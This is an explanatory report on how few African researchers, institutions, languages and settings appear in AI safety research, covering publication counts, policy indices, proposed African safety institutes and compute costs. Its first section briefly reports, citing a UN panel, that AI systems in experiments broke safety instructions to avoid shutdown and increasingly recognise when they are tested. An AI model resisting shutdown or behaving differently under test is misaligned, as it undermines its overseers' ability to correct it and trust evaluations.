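# What AI safety research loses when African researchers and contexts are largely absent

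## What AI safety research is and what it means to be absent from it

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. The harms range from a chatbot's unreliable answers to a future system that its developers can no longer control. Researchers work at universities, non-profit groups and AI companies and, since 2023, at AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Much of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time.

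Companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the first assessment by a 40-scientist panel that the General Assembly set up in 2025. More than a billion people, including many Africans, now use conversational AI every week. Yet few of the people who research its safety work in Africa, and few safety tests use African languages or settings.

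### Narrow and broad definitions

In its narrow sense, "AI safety" covers dangers that grow with a model's abilities. Researchers ask whether a model will deceive the people testing it, whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether a system that acts on its own could escape human control. Some of these dangers involve misalignment, where a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. The United Nations panel reports that AI systems in experiments have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

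Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) define the field much more broadly in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, to cover the security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential risks of frontier models. They distinguish safety from two narrower subjects, AI security (protecting models, data and infrastructure against attackers) and alignment (the technical work of making a system's objectives match human intentions). Their list of African risks includes voice cloning aimed at customers of financial apps, power cuts that take a diagnostic tool offline during use, and the loss of entry-level jobs. In practice they count any AI system that does serious damage, including some that fall outside their own definition, such as the Ugandan police's facial-recognition cameras, which are not frontier models.

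In *A new writing series*, Okolo (2025) defines AI safety as work to make AI systems reliable, aligned with human values and free of serious harm, a definition most safety researchers would accept. Okolo objects that the dominant discussion favours abstract future scenarios over harms that already fall on marginalised communities.

Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI, a Ghanaian company, is an African researcher working on AI safety in the narrowest sense, so this is not a dispute between continents. At a webinar in September 2025, Akogo described an experiment in which an AI agent without safety guardrails designed toxic substances. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* reports that Akogo warned the audience that people were not taking the danger seriously enough.

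The definition of AI safety still affects how much the field seems to lose from African absence. Suppose a lending algorithm rejects market traders because they have no payslips. This is a consumer protection problem outside the field under the narrow definition, but a safety failure that the field overlooked under the broad one. A broad enough definition makes the loss large almost automatically, so anyone making a claim about the loss has to name the harm and say who could have found it.

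### Model risk and deployment risk

*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) distinguishes model risk from deployment risk. Model risk is harm that comes from what a model can do, such as deceiving people or assisting a cyberattack. Deployment risk is harm that arises when a model interacts with particular institutions and people. Orembo's examples include credit scoring that excludes informal workers, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot realistically refuse, and automated welfare decisions with no route of appeal. Orembo accepts that the dangers of frontier models are real, but objects that AI safety institutes concentrate on them and argues that a model can pass every frontier evaluation and still do harm in another country because the relationships around it are different there.

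For example, a developer might test a model for deception, help with weapons and hacking, and the model might pass. A hospital might then use it to translate discharge instructions for patients, some of whom read Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia with seven to nine million speakers. None of the developer's tests would have checked whether the model translates "antibiotic" correctly into Tigrinya.

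In *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) ran 1,000 English medical sentences through Google Translate, half into Amharic and half into Tigrinya. Google Translate is not a frontier model, but doctors use it with patients. Native speakers rated each translation for meaning and clinical risk, and a physician who speaks both languages checked the ratings. Google Translate consistently translated "antibiotics" into Tigrinya as "insecticide". One translated note told a patient that the hospital had given them insecticide through a drip and was sending them home with more to swallow. Another translation dropped the "no" from an instruction to put no weight on a limb.

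The raters judged 46.6% of the translated doctor–patient sentences inadequate. This is not the error rate for typical messages, because the researchers chose sentences whose meaning had drifted by different amounts when the tool translated them back into English. They also did not follow any patients, so the study shows that the tool produced dangerous text, but not that anyone was injured. It does establish that the error recurs and that a test for deception or weapons knowledge would never reveal it.

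The same case shows where Orembo's distinction becomes unclear. The missing word is a fault in the model, and a laboratory anywhere could find it by testing Tigrinya medical sentences. The fault becomes dangerous when a clinic has no interpreter. By contrast, no examination of the model would reveal that a welfare system has no appeals process. Orembo makes a similar point about remedies, arguing that a transparency report does much less good where courts, data protection authorities and journalists cannot act on it. Better test sets would therefore catch some deployment risks, but finding others requires studying the place of use. The United Nations panel likewise says that evaluators should assess the deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, rather than the model alone. The difference between test conditions and conditions of use can be called a "portability gap".

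### Low-resource languages

Tigrinya is a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text and few datasets, regardless of how many people speak it. Danish has roughly as many speakers as Tigrinya but far more text online.

Language models and translation tools learn from text, so they make particular kinds of error when text is scarce. Nigatu and colleagues found the English word "mass", in the sense of a lump in the body, translated into Amharic as "collection", and "stool" translated as a small chair. They think the first error likely occurred because general translation data contains the everyday sense of "mass" but lacks the medical one.

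People in Africa speak more than 2,000 languages, and even some with tens of millions of speakers, such as Hausa and Amharic, are low-resource. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to harmful requests in seven African languages, each with over 10 million speakers. It classes all seven as low-resource, though it describes them as among the continent's better-resourced languages. It excludes the languages with the fewest resources, partly because models understand them too poorly for a safety test to mean much.

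This can change. The United Nations panel cites an estimate that more than 1,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages already have the social and digital foundations needed to be usefully included in AI systems. Those languages lack investment in public datasets and tests.

### How a safety evaluation runs

A safety evaluation starts from a way harm could happen and tests whether a system could contribute to it. The work usually has four steps, and evaluators use knowledge of a place or a language differently in each. Fraud is a convenient example because the United Nations panel remarks that an AI-powered scam in East Africa might use mobile money and local languages.

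Evaluators begin with a **threat model**, a structured account of who could cause harm, through which weaknesses, and to whom. A team in California might picture a forged email from a bank. Segun and colleagues describe fraudsters in Ghana who have used deepfakes to impersonate a victim's relatives and ask for mobile money. Evaluators who have never used mobile money are unlikely to think of this kind of fraud, and so are unlikely to test for it.

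**Test.** Next they turn the threat model into tasks or requests, put them to the system and grade the answers. This requires people who can write a request as a Swahili speaker would, and people who can tell whether the answer would work as a scam or is only garbled. Their skills matter because, according to the United Nations panel, models produce unsafe output more readily in low-resource languages than in English. Many standard tests of general ability are slanted too. Okolo points out that two widely used ones, TruthfulQA and SuperGLUE, rely on knowledge of American law, politics and culture.

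**Threshold.** The evaluators, or the company that employs them, then decide how much dangerous behaviour to accept. A single overall limit can hide failures in one language. Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful requests, 950 in English and 50 in Swahili, and the developer accepts a harmful-answer rate (the share of harmful requests that the model substantively fulfils) of up to 5%. If the model fulfils 2% of the English requests and 30% of the Swahili ones, it gives 19 harmful answers in English and 15 in Swahili. The overall rate is 3.4%, so the model passes. If the developer applied the limit to each language separately, the model would fail in Swahili. Local knowledge also matters when setting the limit, because a fraud that a bank would refund in one country may cost a family its savings in another.

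**Release decision.** Finally, someone decides whether to release the model, hold it back, add safeguards or restrict who may use it. This nearly always happens inside a company. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, by the count the United Nations panel uses, and the panel notes that developers set their own risk thresholds without external verification. Release decisions can also determine who is protected first. In 2026, developers gave models that are unusually good at finding software flaws only to a select group of organisations, which could repair their own systems before others could.

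African researchers could improve the first two steps from outside a company by publishing a threat model or a set of test requests. The last two are harder to influence. A developer can read a published finding about Swahili fraud and still release the model unchanged, so better evidence prevents harm only when someone with authority over the threshold or the release acts on it. Governments are not in a much better position, because their experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

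### Absent people, institutions and contexts

Africa can be missing from AI safety research in three ways, which complaints about its absence tend to conflate. People are absent when few Africans do the research. Institutions are absent when few African universities, companies or public bodies choose the questions, hold the funding or have access to the models. Contexts are absent when the research leaves out African languages, infrastructure and law, no matter who does it.

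A project can include African contexts and contributors but be led from elsewhere, which a single count would miss. The TukaBench team is led from Mila and McGill University in Montreal, with colleagues at Microsoft. Data collectors in Nigeria wrote the first version of TukaBench's locally grounded requests, and native speakers then adapted them for other parts of the continent.

The translation study differs in that it includes African languages but not African clinics. Two of its authors, native speakers of Amharic and Tigrinya, did the rating, and one of them works at the University of California, Berkeley. Half of the English sentences, however, came from the discharge records of a hospital in Boston. Nigatu and colleagues say that medical datasets are scarce and they had no others to use. They acknowledge that the records may not reflect how doctors practise or speak where the two languages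 are spoken.

People can also be present without influencing the research. Workers in Nairobi have labelled violent and abusive text to make chatbots safer, but had no part in choosing what the companies studied. A government can be in a similar position. Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, but Orembo writes that it still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems for itself.

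This makes African researchers hard to count. The United Nations panel lists Tegawendé Bissyandé under Burkina Faso, while *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, which Bissyandé co-wrote, gives the University of Luxembourg as the affiliation. A tally would therefore include Bissyandé if it went by nationality but not if it went by employer. Neither method would show whether the research used an African language or dealt with an African institution.

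The remedies also differ. A fellowship in Oxford brings a researcher into the field but may take that person away from an African university. A laboratory in Montreal can pay for translating tests into Hausa, which fills a gap in the tests, but people in Montreal still decide what to study next. A new institute in Nairobi or Accra could choose its own questions, though without access to unreleased models it could study only systems already in public use.

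The existence of a gap is therefore weak evidence of how much is lost because of it. Some dangers may work the same way everywhere, and outsiders may be able to find some local ones with hired translators and a good dataset. For each kind of evidence, the question is what people would know, test or prevent if African researchers and contexts were no longer absent, and which of the three absences would have to end for that to happen.

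## How many African researchers and institutions take part, and what has been proposed

Nobody appears to have counted the AI safety researchers in Africa. The available figures measure related things, mainly how many articles African authors publish and how many African governments have a policy on safe AI. Both suggest a small presence, but they are much less useful for judging whether Africans are scarcer in safety research than in AI research generally. The answer affects the remedy, because a continent with few AI researchers needs different help from one whose AI researchers work on other topics.

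### Publications

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counts about 45,000 articles on AI safety, security and related concerns released between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. ETO trained a machine learning model to recognise such articles and ran it over a corpus of hundreds of millions of publications.

Authors at American organisations contributed to 30% of these articles, authors at European ones to 18% and authors at Chinese ones to 12%. Among the most-cited tenth of each year's articles, the American share rises to 44%. Nine of the ten most productive organisations are American, with Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford at the top. ETO gives no figure for any African country. At least 40% of the articles had no author from the United States, Europe or China, but that group covers India, Japan, Canada, Australia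 and Africa, plus every article whose authors have no recorded country.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), puts sub-Saharan Africa's share of all AI publications in computer science, not only those on safety, at 0.83% in 2024. That is roughly 2,100 of the year's 258,000 publications, from a region with about 15% of the world's people. Latin America and the Caribbean had 1.21% and South Asia had 8.25%.

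Africa's true share is higher because Stanford HAI uses the World Bank's regions, which group Egypt, Morocco, Tunisia and Algeria with the Middle East. That group has 4.27% of publications. Another 37.33% have no known country because the database lacks the authors' institutions. If those papers came from the same places as the rest, the sub-Saharan share would be about 1.3%, and it would be higher still if the database omits African universities more often than American ones. The count also covers only publications in English, so it leaves out work in French, Portuguese and Arabic.

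It is therefore unknown whether Africa's share of safety research is lower than its share of AI research. Someone with the underlying data could find out. ETO made a similar comparison for China and found that, relative to American authors, Chinese authors are less prominent in safety than in AI overall. If sub-Saharan Africa had the same share of safety research as of AI research, its authors would appear on roughly 370 to 600 of the 45,000 safety articles, depending on whether the total includes papers of unknown origin. A count well below 370 would mean that something keeps African AI researchers out of safety in particular, while a count within the range would mean that the shortage is in AI research as a whole. The estimate is rough because the two organisations use different databases, classifiers and years.

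### What publication counts miss

Stanford HAI counts by employer, so it credits Britain with the work of Cecil Abungu, a doctoral student at Cambridge who co-wrote two of the main proposals for African safety institutions. This method probably leaves out many Africans working abroad, because Segun and colleagues write that diaspora experts, universities and civil society groups do much of the research and policy work on AI safety.

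Unpublished work, such as tests that a company runs on its own model, is also missing, as is much of what policy organisations publish. The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation in South Africa with a staff of 13, lists more than 45 publications in a single year in its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), but an academic database may not index a white paper or an article on the Center's website.

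The Center describes most of this work as "responsible AI", but much of the African research that a safety tester would need has a different label. Masakhane, a community of researchers who have built language technology for African languages since 2019, publishes mostly as natural language processing. Its members rarely study deception or loss of control, but a team that wants to write harmful requests in Hausa and grade the answers needs their skills and datasets. A count that excludes them understates what Africa could contribute to safety testing, though including them would require a much broader definition of "safety".

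ETO's count of 45,000 articles also errs by including some that have little to do with safety by any definition. ETO describes its own definition as very broad and warns that its model produces false positives.

### Countries with a safety policy

Writers on this subject most readily quote the figure that only 26.8% of African states showed any activity on AI safety. It comes from Segun and colleagues, who took it from the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries that the Global Center runs. National researchers looked for evidence on "Safety, Accuracy and Reliability", one of 19 topics, between November 2021 and November 2023. They counted a country as active if they found at least one government framework, other government action, or initiative by a university, company or civil society group. Eleven of the 41 African countries surveyed, or 26.8%, met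 this standard.

A country needed little evidence to be counted. Kenya was the only African country with evidence of all three kinds, and part of that evidence was a passage in its Digital Masterplan calling for a future strategy to make AI systems safe. Ghana's government was working on a policy framework, and Morocco's human rights council had published a report on AI and digital citizenship. None of these examples involves testing a model. The figure is best read as the share of countries where some institution had publicly taken up the subject. The share with people who do safety research is probably lower.

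The second edition of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026, assessed 135 countries, 39 of them African, on evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. It renamed the topic "Safety and Security" and changed what counts towards it.

| What the index counted | Edition | African countries | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any evidence on safety, accuracy or reliability, including from non-state groups | First | 11 of 41 (26.8%) | Not given by Segun and colleagues |
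| An adopted government framework on safety and security | Second | 8 of 39 (20.5%) | 69 of 135 (51.1%) |
| At least one government-led initiative on safety and security | Second | 8 of 39 (20.5%) | 48 of 135 (35.6%) |

The drop from 26.8% to 20.5% does not show that African activity fell, because the newer figures exclude draft policies and civil society work, either of which could have earned a country its place in the first edition. The eight countries with a framework may or may not be the same as the eight with an initiative, so between eight and sixteen African governments had a framework, an initiative or both. That is 21% to 41%, a range that includes the older figure. Adams and colleagues list five African countries that gained a framework between the editions: Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria.

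Africa trails the rest of the world, but part of the gap is due to one law, the European Union's AI Act. Europe's coverage is 84%, and nine of the ten European countries that gained a framework did so through the Act. Asia and Oceania, which have no such law, reach 53%. Africa's average score on the topic is 14 out of 100, against a world average of 34. Africa had the lowest average of any region in the first edition, but the eight Caribbean countries now average 12.

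Policy scores are also a poor guide to where research happens, because a country can have an AI policy framework or safety researchers without having the other. South Africa is home to the Global Center and several of the continent's other safety groups, yet Adams and colleagues give its government 10.8 out of 100 for AI policy overall, below Ethiopia's 33.6 and Libya's 32.0. South Africa's score for civil society engagement is 43.7, the highest in Africa.

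### The organisations and their people

The newest of the research bodies is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security in Cape Town. The University of Cape Town's AI Initiative and the Global Center on AI Governance lead it jointly, under Jonathan Shock and Rachel Adams. They launched it after the paper by Segun and colleagues was published in August 2025, with a multi-year grant from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. The Hub's remit covers the reliability of AI systems and their protection against attack, and it plans to offer degree programmes and professional training. The main work the Global Center reports so far is a project on harms to women and girls. Researchers meet community organisations in "learning circles" to build a classification and a register of these harms, and look for gaps in the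 policies meant to address them.

This is safety research in the broad sense, but other groups work closer to the narrow sense. AI Safety South Africa, also in Cape Town, and AI Safety Nigeria teach newcomers about alignment and catastrophic risk. The ILINA Program in Nairobi does research and policy analysis, including Grace Chege's 2024 assessment of whether the African Union's AI strategy contains any concrete safety proposals. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) lists three existing hubs on which a larger effort could build: ILINA, Action Lab Africa, and the MIND Institute at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg.

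On the broad definition, clearly more than ten people do AI safety work in Africa, although people in the field sometimes say there are ten or fewer. The paper by Segun and colleagues alone has 25 authors, about 20 of whom list an employer based on the continent. These include seven at the Global Center, four at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana, and three at South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council. This count doesn't include anyone from the groups that run courses.

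The remark may be about right under the narrow definition. Most of the 20 work for organisations that study policy, law or society. Five are at the Ghanaian university or the University of Cape Town, where one might expect technical work on models, but their affiliations do not show what they work on. The Global Center's 13 staff work on courses, communications and an index of 135 countries as well as safety.

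Adding up the author lists would overstate the number of researchers, because the same names recur. Six of the seven people who wrote the index's second edition also wrote the paper by Segun and colleagues, and *Building regional capacity* shares two of its three authors with that paper. The organisation that compiles the index has used it to argue for an African safety institute, and now co-leads a hub that does some of what such an institute would do. The index's data are public, and its low African figures are consistent with the publication counts. But the statistics and the proposals come largely from the same group of people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

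Far more people seem to be interested than there are posts. The Global Center on AI Governance planned a free online course on responsible AI for 200 people and admitted more than 1,000. Its certificate course in Cape Town also drew more applicants than it could take. Enrolling in an introductory course is very different from doing research, but these numbers make it hard to argue that Africans are absent for lack of interest.

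African institutions also play a modest part in international work. According to Wiaterek and colleagues, representatives of Rwanda, Nigeria and Kenya advised on the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, the field's main shared review of the evidence. The civil society reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) include the African Centre for Technology Studies, a think tank in Nairobi. In February 2026 fifteen organisations from Africa, India, Latin America and elsewhere launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI to gather evidence on harms and bring it into debates on safety standards. The fifteen include the Global Center, Masakhane's African Languages Hub and the University of Pretoria's AI Initiative. Advisers and reviewers get a useful chance to correct a document, but by then someone else has usually decided what it is about.

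### Kenya's place in the Network

Kenya is the only African member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), a group of AI safety institutes and government offices that test models jointly. The Network was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, represented the country at its launch in the United States in November 2024.

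Kenya joined without an AI safety institute of its own. In August 2025 Segun and colleagues reported that no African country had one, although several had teams that respond to computer security incidents. The Cape Town hub belongs to a university and a research organisation, and no government has given it authority to examine a model or ask a developer for access, so it does not serve as such an institute. Orembo was still calling for a regional institute in 2026.

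Kenya is a member of the Network, so Wiaterek and colleagues overstate the case when they write of Africa's "exclusion" from it. They argue that governments taking part in such forums learn of risks that nobody would otherwise tell them about, and that countries outside miss intelligence they could use to protect themselves. Kenya's membership addresses this concern for Kenya, but it does much less for Nigeria, Ethiopia or Senegal unless Kenya passes on what it hears and has enough specialists to recognise what matters.

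### Proposals for new institutions

Segun and colleagues propose a five-part plan. The first part is an approach to policy that starts from the human rights of the people most exposed to harm, with legal safeguards and a say for affected communities. The second and most ambitious part is an African AI Safety Institute. It would test models developed in Africa, study risks in the region and help governments and regulators deal with those risks. It would also seek access to enough computing power to evaluate frontier models, and represent African priorities abroad.

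The third part is public education about AI, from schools to ministries. The fourth is a warning system that would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation in real time across social media, messaging services and radio, along with test sets in more than 25 African languages. The last is a yearly forum on AI safety and security under the African Union, with all 55 member states and a mandate of at least ten years. The forum would publish an annual report on risks and incidents, draft model regulations and negotiate with technology companies for the whole continent.

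Anyone, including a laboratory in California, could use the test sets the week they came out. Public education might eventually produce researchers, but its immediate purpose is to help people recognise fake videos or unreliable answers.

Wiaterek and colleagues propose a smaller and quicker step, in which the Africa AI Council would first convene a temporary working group of existing African safety experts. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, set up the Council, which a summit in Kigali endorsed in April 2025. The working group could begin at once. It would work out a common African position on AI risks and could represent the Council at international meetings. It would then prepare a permanent regional task force to check that the models used across Africa meet safety standards, and to study how particular risks appear in particular countries so that governments can base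 their rules on research.

They argue for a regional body mainly on grounds of speed and money. Recommended timetables for building national AI governance run from 12 months to more than 24, and many countries lack the specialists to start. A shared task force could act in the meantime, then become a forum for exchanging methods as the national units developed. Orembo also proposes a regional institute, but would place it under the African Union.

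Of the two possible parent bodies, the African Union has the wider membership. Its continental AI strategy already calls for an annual conference on AI safety and security and for a group of experts on AI and peace, and the Union has since appointed the expert group. Of the five points in the plan, the yearly forum therefore has the firmest official backing. The Africa AI Council is newer and may be able to act faster, but its stated purpose is to use AI to transform African economies, and Wiaterek and colleagues themselves expect it to avoid positions that lean heavily on regulation. A safety task force there would depend on a council whose main purpose is to speed up AI adoption.

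### Cost, access to models and political sponsorship

A full institute would be expensive, and Segun and colleagues do not estimate the cost of the one they propose. They acknowledge that a shortage of computing power already makes it difficult for African groups to run complex automated tests on frontier models. The standard reply is that many countries could share one institute, which works well for anything every member needs in the same form, such as computing time or staff who can run evaluations. It works less well for local knowledge, because a team in one capital would still need people who know how mobile money fraud works in Ghana and how clinics keep records in Ethiopia, and those costs rise with the number of countries it serves.

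Both proposals refer to sovereignty, but Canadian and British public money supports the Cape Town hub and the Global Index. An employee of the IDRC, which funds both the hub and the Index, co-wrote the five-point plan with 24 others. This does not show that the funders influence the findings, and much less capacity would exist without them. But a change in Canadian or British aid policy could eliminate much of that capacity, which is an argument for African governments to pay for at least part of any new institute.

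An African institute without access to unreleased models could still do a good deal of testing on released ones. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, a connection that lets outside programs send requests to a model. The second most common form of release was unrestricted open weights, which anyone may download and run. A team in Nairobi can use either to test whether a model helps with fraud when someone asks in Swahili, and can publish the result. Such tests need no special permission and cost far less than a national institute.

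Public access does not cover unreleased models or a company's own safety data. Segun and colleagues propose that the African Union's forum bargain with developers collectively, reasoning that 55 states have more weight together than any one of them has alone. This is reasonable, but the forum would need to offer something developers want, such as access to public contracts, and member states would have to keep bargaining together even when a company offered one of them a better deal. Joining the Network is a quicker way to get access for a government that can do so, provided it also has people able to evaluate what it sees.

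Political sponsorship is the hardest problem. Governments would sponsor a safety institute under the African Union or a council of governments, but governments also cause some of the harms in the broad definition. Adams and colleagues found credible evidence that 35 states, including Ghana, Kenya and Uganda, had used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to rights or the rule of law. More than half of the cases worldwide involved mass biometric surveillance. The institute's staff would find it awkward to investigate the police cameras of a government on its board.

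The warning system raises the same difficulty more sharply. Segun and colleagues observe that many African leaders have no record of tolerating opposition, and that the Nigerian government tried to get access to Twitter's systems so it could delete posts. They also want authorities to have a tool that finds "incendiary narratives" on messaging services in real time, which could also be used to find dissent. Their commitment to human rights is meant to prevent this, but the system's design and legal terms would have to include safeguards, such as rules on who receives the alerts and whether private messages are off limits.

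To address the general concern about patronage, Wiaterek and colleagues ask that the Council host the working group but leave it independent enough to collaborate with others. They list the task force's degree of autonomy as an open question. Some existing institutes sit inside government departments, while others are independent. A university host such as the one in Cape Town would find it easier to criticise a government, but it would have no power to demand documents from a ministry or a company. The proposals could be combined, with universities and civil society groups publishing tests of public models now and a regional body seeking privileged access later. African governments would then have some evidence of what such research finds before they decide whether to pay for an institute.

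## Compute, literature, funding and priorities as causes of low participation

Four common explanations for the small number of Africans in AI safety research are too little computing power, poor access to the research literature, too little money, and governments with other priorities. The evidence comes mostly from usage records, grant announcements and official documents, and much of it concerns AI research as a whole. To explain why African researchers are scarce in safety specifically, a cause has to affect safety work more than other AI work. A shortage of chips, for example, would hold back someone building a crop-disease detector as much as someone testing a chatbot for deception.

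### Access to processors

The most quoted figure is that only 5% of Africa's AI practitioners have the computing power ("compute") they need. It comes from *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), which analysed usage data on 11,000 members of Zindi, an African network of data scientists that Lee co-founded. About 1% had their own graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. Another 4% rented GPUs from cloud services, mostly for about $1,000 a month. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, which lends GPUs free for limited periods. Tsado and Lee say that a developer in a G7 country can adjust a model every 30 minutes during training, while an African developer may wait up to six days between adjustments.

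The sample is large, but it covers one network, whose members may differ from academic researchers. Using Colab also doesn't show that a person needed more compute than it provides. Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which campaigns for investment in African compute. Some of the article's prices are also hard to reconcile, since renting an A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, costs about $17 an hour in one example and about $33 in another. The same 5% appears in World Economic Forum material and in an essay from the American think tank Brookings, which cites the Zindi data. The figure can therefore appear to come from several surveys when it seems to come from one.

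Tsado and Lee have no comparison group, and academics elsewhere are short of compute too. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, not limited to Africa. A typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, which is far more compute than a laptop provides but far less than a company has, and 85% of respondents had no cloud budget.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that compute correlates with citations and national funding. This doesn't show that extra GPUs would produce better-cited work, because strong research groups may attract both compute and citations.

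### Data centres and what companies have built since

According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, University of Oxford researchers counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large data centres. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had AI chips, and 24 of those countries had hardware suitable for training models. Most were in North America, Europe and Asia. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2026) describes most of Africa as a "compute desert", with the big cloud companies' facilities mainly in South Africa.

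Such maps show only part of the supply. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, for example, counts the cloud regions of nine major providers, which leaves out university machines and smaller companies. Manouan and colleagues cite a count of up to 35 supercomputers in 11 African countries, but most of this capacity serves traditional scientific work such as weather forecasting. Most of the machines with GPUs have old ones. Senegal's Taouey has 48 GPUs of a 2017 design, and Côte d'Ivoire's national machine has 24 of an even older type. Some standard techniques for running language models efficiently work slowly or not at all on such chips.

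Investors have since announced a great deal of new capacity. Hung, Adan and colleagues (2026), in *Financing Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, counted 46 projects worth $12.7 billion between 2019 and 2025, clustered in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt. Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa's company, Cassava Technologies, has the largest plan for GPUs, originally up to 12,000 in five countries at an estimated cost of $720 million. Bannier (2026), in *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*, reports that by November 2026 the company had a path to 40,000 and its data centres were filling faster than expected. Popa (2026), in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*, describes talks with American and Middle Eastern investors to pay for more chips. According to Whitehead (2026), in *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*, the two companies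 opened the facility in September 2026 and rent its GPUs to government bodies and businesses.

The World Economic Forum puts the unmet demand for training models in Africa at 7 million GPU-hours over three years. About 270 GPUs running continuously would meet that demand. Even if the true demand were ten times as high, Cassava's original plan would cover it several times over. It is harder to say who can afford the chips. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for schemes that give researchers access to compute and found none documented at Cassava. The University of Cape Town has its own scheme, the African Compute Initiative, which is adding GPUs partly for safety research.

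### How much compute safety research needs

The compute that safety research requires depends on the kind of work.

Training a frontier model is beyond the means of every African university and nearly all others. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* notes that Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, found no notable model from academia in 2024. But small models are feasible. Lelapa AI in South Africa trained InkubaLM, a model for five African languages, on eight A100 GPUs using free credits from Microsoft.

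Researchers who study a model's internals record what happens inside the network as it processes text, for instance to find out whether it represents a request as harmful before it refuses. They need the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) on a machine they control. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes of memory and fits on a good gaming graphics card. One with 70 billion takes up 140 gigabytes and needs several data-centre chips. Free Colab sessions are too short for much of this work, so compute is a real barrier here.

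**Testing through a paid interface.** The developer runs the model and charges for each request, so the researcher needs only a laptop.

A test of 1,000 harmful requests in each of seven African languages would produce 7,000 answers to grade. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and African languages usually need more tokens than English. This example assumes 200 tokens per request and 1,000 per answer. It also assumes prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, which are in the range developers have charged for strong models, and pay of $10 an hour for native speakers.

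| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the model reads | 1.4 million tokens | $7 |
| Answers the model writes | 7 million tokens | $175 |
| Extra reasoning before each answer, for some models | 35 million tokens | $875 |
| Translating the requests, at 3 minutes each | 350 hours | $3,500 |
| Grading the answers, at 2 minutes each | 233 hours | $2,330 |

The model costs between about $180 and $1,060, and labour costs about $5,800. Different assumptions would change these totals, but labour would still cost more unless the researcher tested many models or used a language model to grade the answers.

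The price of running models is also falling quickly. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering one question on a PhD-level science test at a fixed standard cost about 30 cents. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. At those prices, the cost of answering 7,000 questions would have fallen from $2,100 to $2.80. But the estimate is for a fixed level of ability, and safety researchers often need to test the newest model at whatever price its developer charges. Tests of agents, which may work for hours on one task, also use far more tokens than single questions.

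Even a small cloud bill can be hard to pay. Manouan and colleagues note that cloud services generally require an internationally accepted bank card and rarely accept mobile money, while credit card ownership in sub-Saharan Africa averaged 4.2% in 2021. Providers also charge in dollars, so a fall in the naira or the cedi raises the cost of a test for a Nigerian or Ghanaian researcher. A university or non-profit group with a dollar account can avoid both problems, but a student working alone often cannot.

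Some useful testing needs very little compute. Adan and colleagues examined twelve completed evaluation projects concerning Africa from 2022 to 2025, a sample that cannot show how many projects never started because they lacked compute. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 GPU-hours to study how much data speech recognition needs in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. South African universities built a collection of more than 115,000 tweets in five languages on their own computers and paid cloud services, with no outside funding. Lack of compute is therefore a strong explanation for the scarcity of African work on training and a moderate one for the scarcity of work on model internals, but a weak one for the scarcity of tests on released models.

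### Dependence on what developers share

Affordable computing does not help outside researchers study a model if its developer will not let them use it. The Brookings essay examines whether "open-access AI", which it defines broadly to include downloadable weights, paid interfaces and staged releases, could help African researchers take part in safety research. Open access lets outsiders examine a model and, if they have the weights, retrain it to behave more safely.

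The essay's main objection is that developers alone decide what to share and with whom, and can change their minds. OpenAI and the French company Mistral started with strong commitments to openness but later became less open. Sienka Dounia, an alignment researcher at the ILINA Program, said in a January 2025 interview for the essay that requests for access to models met with scepticism. This is one person's experience, and the essay does not compare it with that of little-known researchers elsewhere.

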